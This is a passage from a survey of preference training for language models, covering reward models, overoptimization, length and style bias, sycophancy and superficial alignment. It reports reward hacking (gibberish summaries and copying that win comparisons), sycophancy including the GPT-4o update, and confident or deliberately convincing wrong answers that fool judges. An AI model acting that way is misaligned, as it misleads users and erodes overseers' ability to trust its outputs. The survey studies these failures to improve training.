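The best-supported explanation is that judging can be simpler to learn than producing. To judge a path through a maze, someone only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk through the maze she has to know the right turn at every junction. If a reward model can learn the simpler rule from fewer examples, reinforcement learning can find the behaviour that satisfies it. Consistent with this, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose summaries about as well as a reward model of the language model's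 size.

If they are right, the reward model should give little advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as producing. Cartoon captions may be an example, since DPO did somewhat better than RLHF there and even experts found good captions hard to tell apart. But the caption study was not designed to test this, and the summarization experiments used an AI judge.

### Combining many judges

A group of judges can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

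0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 ≈ 0.82

For five raters, the figure is about 87%. A model trained on the majority's choices could therefore learn a more reliable standard of quality than any individual rater has.

The 73% figure comes from studies that measured how often people agreed with each other, not how often they were right. Stiennon and colleagues tested pooling directly. On comparisons where they had enough shared labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers' choices had always been right and the labelers' errors independent, pooling three labelers should have raised agreement to about 81%.

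This could mean that the labelers shared some errors, but the researchers were inconsistent too, agreeing with each other only 73% of the time in one part of the data. If everyone's errors are independent, that rate implies that each researcher was right about 84% of the time and each labeler about 82%. A majority of three labelers would then be right about 92% of the time but agree with a researcher only about 78% of the time, very close to the measured 77%. The calculation is rough and can't detect errors that researchers and labelers had in common.

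Developers don't need several labels for each comparison to get some of this benefit. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one, to cover more summaries. A reward model that learns from tens of thousands of single labels can average out the errors of the people who supplied them. On one set of news summaries, the larger reward model agreed with the majority of a group of labelers 80% of the time, compared with 74.5% for an individual labeler. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of a difference, but pooling would produce this pattern.

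Better judging also makes selection more effective. If one judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the average score of five such judges has a correlation of about 0.79, again assuming independent errors. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of 64 attempts then rises from 1.2 standard deviations to about 1.9.

Pooling judgments doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, and it can make the result less accurate. Suppose that on some kind of subtle error, each rater picks the right answer only 40% of the time because the wrong one sounds better. A majority of five is then right only about 32% of the time. A reward model can also exaggerate a bias, such as a preference for longer summaries. When people edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model in the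 summarization study scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### Going beyond the examples

Leaving out mistakes and choosing among attempts both work only if the model or its contributors already produce good outputs at least sometimes. Comparisons can also teach a model to do something that nobody has shown it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by having people compare short clips of them in action. The people were not experts and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. The researchers report that about an hour of human time was enough to teach complex new behaviours.

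A simulated one-legged robot, called a "hopper", learned to do a backflip without anyone demonstrating one. People only chose which of two clips looked more like a backflip. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later test of the same method on the same task, using 350 human judgments. The researchers collected the first 200 on clips of a robot moving at random.

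The method works in rounds: people compare clumsy attempts, training makes the better ones more common, and people then compare the improved attempts. Meta followed a similar cycle for Llama 2, collecting comparisons in weekly batches. If each round makes one kind of good attempt 20 times more likely relative to ordinary ones, five rounds make it about 3 million times more likely. The model can then produce behaviour that it would almost never have produced at the start. But each round has to include some attempts that are better than before, and the judges have to be able to recognise them as better.

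Brown and colleagues showed in 2019 that a program can also surpass a fixed set of poor demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a reward model to score the better ones higher. It then trains a program to get as high a score as possible.

Suppose a reward model is trained on three clips in which a robot walks one, two and three metres before it falls. If the model learns that further is better, it will score a ten-metre walk above any of the clips, and a robot trained on it may learn to walk that far. But suppose the robot also leaned further forward in the better clips. A model that learns that leaning forward is better would train the robot to lean until it falls. Both rules rank the three clips correctly, so the clips alone can't show which one the model has learned.

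Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related problem in 2023, in which the supervisor knows less than the model it trains. They trained a small language model using correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model on the small model's labels, including the errors. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, describes the experiments in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

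The larger model did better than its supervisor on a range of language tasks, though not as well as it would have with correct labels. But as a reward model, it hardly improved on its supervisor. This is a bad sign for preference training, since the reward model is the part of the process where improving on the human supervisors matters most.

Leike takes this as some evidence that RLHF will stop working well once models are more capable than the people judging them. He also points out that people differ from small models and, at the time of the talk, could usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

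In the same talk, he describes an attempt to make a model's work easier to check. His team trained one model to write correct solutions to school maths problems that would convince a small checking model, and another to write wrong solutions that would convince it. They gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. As the training went on, people became faster and more accurate. When the team trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. But the model with easily checked solutions fell well short of the results it could otherwise have achieved. If this holds for other tasks, developers may have to choose between a model that outdoes its judges and one whose work they can check.

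### When more optimization makes things worse

All the gains from selection and extrapolation depend on a reward model that only approximates human judgment. Researchers often relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Stiennon and colleagues trained models against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with the posters' own. The summaries improved with light optimization. As optimization increased, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

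At a divergence of about 250, the summaries were barely English. One post was about an employee who had left a password on a work computer and whose replacement spent all day watching Netflix. The model's summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Other summaries used many of the same odd phrases, and "postponees" also appeared in the summary of a post about a man who wanted to take up gymnastics. The summaries still gave a rough idea of each post, but no person would have preferred them.

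It is expensive to measure this decline with human judges, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place. They treated its scores as true quality, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results well:

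best-of-n: quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (a − b × log d)

Quality here means the gain over the starting model. The number a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's flaws offset that rise. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, and quality falls back to its starting level at a divergence of 25. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 attempts, while losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore usually requires too much computation to continue before it does much harm, a safeguard that reinforcement learning lacks.

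For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a slightly better reward model can make a big difference. With a at 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises peak quality by about a third.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at about the same divergence.

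In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not measurably improve quality at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The decline also shows that the simple model of a noisy judge is incomplete. If a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher-scoring output would always raise expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. Since quality falls, at least some of the errors must be of another kind. Most likely, the reward model gives far too high a score to some unusual outputs unlike those in its training data.

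Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's choices are used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

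Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, it grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. With few comparisons, extra optimization soon stops helping, because the reward model has nothing more to contribute. With little divergence allowed, extra comparisons are wasted. The researchers therefore recommend increasing the allowed divergence in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

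They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and, like Gao and colleagues, used a large reward model instead of people to label them. The highest quality they could reach followed √(log M) closely, although log M fitted almost as well in several cases. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

Both formulas imply that adding comparisons brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 3.2 to 3.6. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human judges or with full reinforcement learning. If it holds there, a developer who wants a model to outdo its contributors by a wider margin may gain more from a better starting model, or from judges who share fewer biases, than from many more comparisons of the same kind.

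## Substance or presentation: what judges reward

A judge in a hurry may choose the summary that is easiest to check over the most informative one. A model trained on such choices can win more comparisons without improving the content of its summaries. OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem a year before their successful work on Reddit summaries.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Workers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers trained each summarizer on 60,000 of these choices. In the final tests, three workers judged the summaries of each text, and the majority vote decided the winner.

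| Comparison (win rate of the first) | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model against human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| Preference-trained model against imitation model | 97% | 80% |
| First three sentences of the text against references | 97% | 89% |
| Preference-trained model against first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The model beat the human-written references by a wide margin, mostly by copying. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The first three sentences of the source text did even better than the model's output.

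Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers" because they skipped useless openings. The model's summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". Even this ability may not have come from fine-tuning, since GPT-2 already skipped greetings beforehand.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the preference-trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the source supported. The imitation model managed this in only 8 Reddit summaries and 19 news summaries, because it paraphrased badly and often mixed up names. The researchers told labelers to penalize false statements but gave them no instructions about copying, so the labelers had good reason to prefer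 copied sentences to a bad paraphrase.

This doesn't explain why the labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of them were mainly checking for copying, which is much quicker than reading closely. Collecting comparisons continuously while the model trained made quality control harder, and the researchers did not notice the problem in time.

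The labelers' choices also differed a lot from the researchers' own. Two researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler did so 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

A year later, larger models judged by closely supervised labelers won only 61% to 70% of their comparisons with the posters' summaries. Taking the majority of three labelers would raise 70% to only about 78% if their choices were independent. The weaker model got the higher win rate from the less careful judges, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and the selection of posts also changed between the two studies.

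### Length

Researchers have measured the preference for longer answers more thoroughly than most other biases. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues applied RLHF to small Llama models using three kinds of data: WebGPT's human comparisons, upvotes on the technical question site Stack Exchange, and artificial pairs of chat replies in which a model was prompted to make one reply worse. Training on the WebGPT data lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230.

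To find out how much of the improvement came from length, they sorted the answers from before and after RLHF by length into groups 20 tokens wide. Within each group, they calculated the difference between the two models' average reward-model scores. They then averaged these differences across groups, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

| Training data | Total gain in reward score | Gain at matched length | Share not due to length |
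|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| Artificial chat pairs | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, and the share rose to 15%. On Stack Exchange, the original answers were already close to the length limit, so the model could gain less by writing more.

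They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

A reward formula based only on length gives a 117-token answer a reward of 0.75 when the target is 156 tokens. On the WebGPT questions, a model trained with this formula beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length formula did one point better than ordinary RLHF. However, the judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may have their own bias towards length.

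The judges weren't simply choosing the longer answer, though. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT questions, even though it was longer on average than the answers from the model trained on the formula. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty may have led that model to write longer answers that were also more descriptive. If so, rewarding length can improve content indirectly.

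The WebGPT reward model seems to have learned little besides length. It picked the human-preferred answer in 61.5% of new pairs. After the researchers balanced its training data so that longer answers were no more likely to win than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another training change halved the link between length and reward without reducing accuracy, so a reward model doesn't have to depend on length that much.

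These were small models from 2023, and people don't always put length first. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared what people and models favour. For each feature, the researchers took the share of pairs in which the preferred text had more of it, minus the share in which it had less. In the Reddit summary data, people most strongly favoured summaries that matched the post's intent (0.60) and level of formality (0.59). When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write summaries that would deserve scores from 1 to 5, those written for higher scores were almost always longer (0.98).

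In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. It listed clarity for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and concision for 15%. These reasons are a model's guesses, although other people who looked at the same pairs usually found them plausible. Accuracy may also appear less often because both answers were correct.

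### Confident mistakes

A confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either a cautious or an authoritative tone. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked specific errors and a third rated how assertive the writing was. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

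The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone raised the ratings. The comparison of error counts is stronger evidence, though the researchers knew the hypothesis when they checked the answers themselves.

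Hosking and colleagues also found that refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings more than any other error they studied, and that factual errors had a much smaller effect. A rater can spot a refusal at once, but finding a factual error often means looking something up.

The researchers had less evidence about whether RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, answers from Meta's Llama 2 chat model sounded more assertive than those from a model that the AI company Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without the same kind of reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many other ways, so they call this result preliminary.

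In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Researchers reported in 2024 that human evaluators approved a model's wrong answers more often after it was trained with RLHF, with false-positive rates rising by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming.

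### Agreement with the user

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by confirming a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in the comparisons Anthropic had collected for its early assistant (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023).

GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. Predictions based on these features matched the crowdworker's choice in 71.3% of new pairs and were about as accurate as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was one of the strongest features, but truthful replies also had an advantage.

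In a second test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with the user above a correction that gave no reasons 95% of the time. This may be partly because the agreeing reply was fuller. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

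Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold these misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They were probably fooled, because they had no internet access and the researchers had chosen each reply that agreed with a misconception as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the reward model, but the model being trained was already sycophantic before that stage. With best-of-n sampling instead, two of the three forms measured became less common.

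More recent work finds only a weak general preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply endorsed it. The gap in this table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

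| Dataset | Equally agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, judges prefer agreement more strongly when the user is right, which is less worrying. In Chatbot Arena, judges strongly prefer replies that endorse users' mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, which Meta researchers built to study people's differing values across five countries, judges slightly prefer replies that disagree with such claims.

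Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way each project asked for judgments explains some of this. Arena visitors ask their own questions and pick the answer they prefer, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid to act as users. The prompts and the pairs of replies also differed, so it is hard to say how much the instructions mattered.

AI judges can favour agreement too. When the same researchers trained a small Llama model, rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. Emphasizing randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

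### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI learned in 2025 that users' approval can mislead on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

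The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI concluded its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

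OpenAI had evidence of a problem before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off". But the update had done well in A/B tests, which compare how different users react to different versions, and OpenAI released it.

So a model can do better with real users and still be worse by its developer's standards. OpenAI hasn't published win rates for the update, and the explanation comes from OpenAI itself, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the thumbs data alone.

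### Correcting for style

Matching by length works only where both models write answers of similar length, and it gets harder when researchers also want to match headings, lists and bold text. Chatbot Arena uses a regression instead. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, but assigns a strength to each language model instead of a score to each answer.

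In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site described adding length and formatting to the calculation. In simplified form, the new formula is

P(A beats B) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in formatting )

The researchers record the length and formatting of both answers in every vote. They then estimate the models' strengths and the weights w₁ and w₂ together, and rank the models by strength alone. The regression can separate strength from length and formatting because each model's answers vary in both. If a usually wordy model still wins when its answer is the shorter one, its estimated strength is higher.

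Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's extra length and formatting account for 0.30 of that lead, its corrected lead is 0.11, and it would win about 53% of comparisons between answers of the same style. If they are worth 0.50, its corrected lead is −0.09, and B would win slightly more often.

The real ranking changed similarly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had placed surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models had placed lower than many users expected. With the style correction, GPT-4o-mini fell and the Claude models rose.

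Some differences between GPT-4o-mini and Claude were in substance rather than style. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports, from a look at individual votes, that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. A user who wanted an answer had good reason to vote against a refusal, however it was formatted.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes how the site's researchers later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. This is necessary because any style feature missing from the formula still counts towards a model's strength. Correcting for length and lists, for instance, would not remove the effect of the overconfident tone that Hosking and colleagues studied.

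AlpacaEval, an automatic test, corrects for length in much the same way as Stiennon and colleagues did for the Reddit summaries. A language model acts as the judge, comparing each tested model's answers with a baseline model's answers to the same instructions. Developers could raise their scores just by making answers longer, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a regression to remove the effect. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the tested model and the difference in length. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length difference to zero, predict the judge's choice for every instruction, and average the predictions.

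The length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge had favoured longer answers even more than Arena's visitors did. The higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected score measures accuracy, since Arena's visitors are also biased. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of models' knowledge, safety and ability to follow instructions.

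A developer can still influence the corrected score by telling the model how long to make its answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length requested. Some of those answers may really have been better, because shortening an answer can remove useful content and lengthening it can add some.

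All these corrections can remove credit for substance along with credit for presentation. Suppose readers care only about how many important clauses a contract summary covers, and each clause takes 15 words to explain. One model's summary covers five clauses in 75 words, and another's covers three in 45. Readers prefer the longer summary for its content, but a regression that includes length and leaves out coverage would attribute the whole advantage to length. The correction would then rate the two models as equal, even though the first is more useful.

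Arena, as the website is now called, gives a similar warning about emotional tone. Its analysis is observational, and a positive tone may go along with better answers. Researchers could avoid some of this difficulty with an experiment that adds sentences with no new information to a random half of the answers. If judges prefer the longer answers, length alone is influencing them.

### Checking the content

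A more direct approach is to score accuracy separately from style, but raters find it hard to keep the two apart. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong question. They told crowdworkers to judge facts independently of the request, and these answers were as likely to be factually correct as the others. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, apparently because a bad overall impression affected their other ratings.

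Wu and Aji found that asking for separate ratings made language models better judges, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments. People may need sources and enough time to check claims, as well as a separate rating for accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues also suggested that judges could describe what is wrong with each summary or propose a correction, instead of picking the better one. Two people may disagree about which flaw matters more but agree that both are real. A specific complaint is also easier for someone else to verify than a preference.

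Experts with access to sources should catch more errors than crowd workers without them, though they cost more and presentation can still sway them. Another option is to rewrite both pieces of work in the same style before anyone judges them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), which compared research proposals by a language model with proposals by experts in natural language processing. A language model put all the proposals into the same style and format, and a researcher checked that the human ones had kept their content. Rewriting makes less sense for jokes or fiction, where readers are largely judging the wording. A rewriting model may also fix mistakes or add new ones without anyone noticing.

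Expert reviewers rated the AI's proposals as more novel than the human ones. All the proposals had the same format, so tidier presentation is unlikely to be the main reason. But the reviewers could judge only how promising an idea seemed from the written proposal.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from an expert or from the AI, and had them carry it out and write a four-page paper. Other researchers reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. The AI ideas' scores fell from their original ratings significantly more than the human ideas' scores did on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

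This result shows that even expert reviewers, reading proposals in a uniform style, had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, but 43 projects are too few to provide strong evidence that the experts' ideas were better. Each project took more than 100 hours of work, over 4,300 hours in total, so few developers are likely to collect training data this way.

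## New ability or easier access: tests against the base model

A preference-trained model's answer can have better content even if the model learned none of that content from comparisons. The base model may have been able to write the same answer, but only occasionally or with the right prompt. To check this, researchers give both models the same problems and compare the results.

### Exams before and after

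Multiple-choice exams are the simplest test, because style earns no points. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base version of GPT-4 with the RLHF version on multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concludes that the model's exam skills come mainly from pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

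Multiple-choice questions are only part of most exams, though. A base model might respond to an essay question by writing more essay questions, and a multiple-choice test can't measure how much RLHF helped with that. Gains on some exams and losses on others can also cancel out in an average.

RLHF made a large difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF version was much better. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. A model that predicts text is likely to choose the proverb because people write it so often, even if its training data also included the fact that old dogs can learn. RLHF may have taught it to answer the question instead of completing the proverb, which would be elicitation. OpenAI did not check its RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may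 also have come from training on them.

On a sample of exam questions, the base model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After post-training (everything OpenAI did after pre-training), the model's probabilities were much less reliable.

The formula for ideal RLHF shows how this could happen without any change in knowledge. Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and these probabilities are accurate. If the reward model scores A one point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises its probability to about 95%. The model picks the same answer as before and gets the same exam score, but it is now far too confident.

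Models keep some information about their uncertainty after preference training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's confidence was substantially better calibrated when the model stated it in words than when researchers read it from the output probabilities.

### Which skills moved

OpenAI's comparison covers all of post-training. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, isolated the preference step. They started with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and trained a separate copy with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. They also tried PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, on some of the same data. The table gives their results with the best dataset, in which GPT-4 had rated answers separately on several qualities.

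| Skill | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Following instructions | – | 44.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

With all 14 datasets, the exam-based score for factual knowledge stayed within one point of its starting value. Truthfulness, measured with TruthfulQA, and instruction following improved most. This resembles the GPT-4 result and the later tests on Tülu 3's data.

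Training on human preferences did not always help. Anthropic's comparisons raised truthfulness by 9 points but instruction following by only about 1. Votes from the 2024 Chatbot Arena dataset raised instruction following by 6.5 points, but lowered coding by 7.4 points and safety from 91.8 to 58.1. Preference training can therefore make an existing ability either easier or harder to access.

The PPO-trained models were also far more likely than the DPO-trained ones to write out their reasoning on maths problems, even when the prompt contained no example of this. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this may explain PPO's advantage in reasoning.

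Preference training can raise scores on fixed-answer questions a lot when the model writes out its reasoning first. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on school maths problems before and after PPO. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy changed little, from 12.2% to 11.0%. As with the gains on Tülu 3's data, though, the model may not have learned any new methods.

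A higher win rate can also come with slightly lower accuracy. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) measured both during preference training. For the win rate, AI judges compared each model with the supervised model it had started from, with a correction for length. Accuracy was the average across ten multiple-choice tests. With DPO, a 360-million-parameter model reached a win rate of 71.8% when its accuracy was 35.0%. Its highest accuracy with DPO, at another point in training or with other settings, was 36.6%, but its win rate was then only 57.1%. The models were small and the preferences came from AI, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to large assistants.

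### The format hypothesis

If training after the base stage adds so little knowledge, perhaps it mainly teaches the model how to present what it knows. *LIMA* (2023) calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches them which formats to use with users.

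A small number of examples should then be enough. The LIMA researchers trained a LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant, and used no preference comparisons. An expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* reports that people judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which means they preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. But GPT-4 also had a much stronger base model, so we can't tell from the gap how much RLHF contributed.

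Lin and colleagues went further in 2023 by leaving the base model unchanged. Their method, URIAL, gets the model to follow instructions with only an explanation of the task and a few worked examples in the prompt. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that superficial methods work "to a certain degree".

That study proposed a stricter test. Its researchers trained only the model's last layer, which turns its internal results into word probabilities, and counted any improvement this produced as superficial. Training this layer alone was not enough for good performance on maths problems. Other critics, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning. They argue that a few examples should bring out all of an ability if the model already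 had it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "already there" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the phrase with something measurable:

complexity = length of the shortest program that, given the model, scores at least δ on the task

Here δ is the target score. A short program means the model needs little extra information to do the task well. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, all in compressed form. No general method can find the shortest program, so each program the researchers build gives only an upper limit on the shortest length.

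Some of these limits are very low. With a minimal prompt, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that short can't hold enough information to teach school maths, so the model must have had most of the skill already.

But the same model reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much larger programs hardly improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept the critics' finding that a few examples don't bring out a model's best performance. They say the hypothesis should specify a target score, because the last few points may need far more information than the first fifty.

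They also compared base models with fully post-trained versions. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best result they could get from the base version on the maths problems was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% for the post-trained one. This fits poorly with the idea that post-training taught only format, though there may be a better program that they didn't find. The post-training data also included the training problems for this test. And since post-training has several stages, the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from training on preferences.

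The small amount of information in preference data is another reason to doubt that comparisons teach many facts. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the 64,832 choices in OpenAI's summarization dataset carry at most about 8 kilobytes, less than many web pages. A model can also learn from the prompts and the answers themselves, but in RLHF those answers usually come from a model. Judging by the maths result, 8 kilobytes is still plenty to adapt a base model.

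### Repeated attempts

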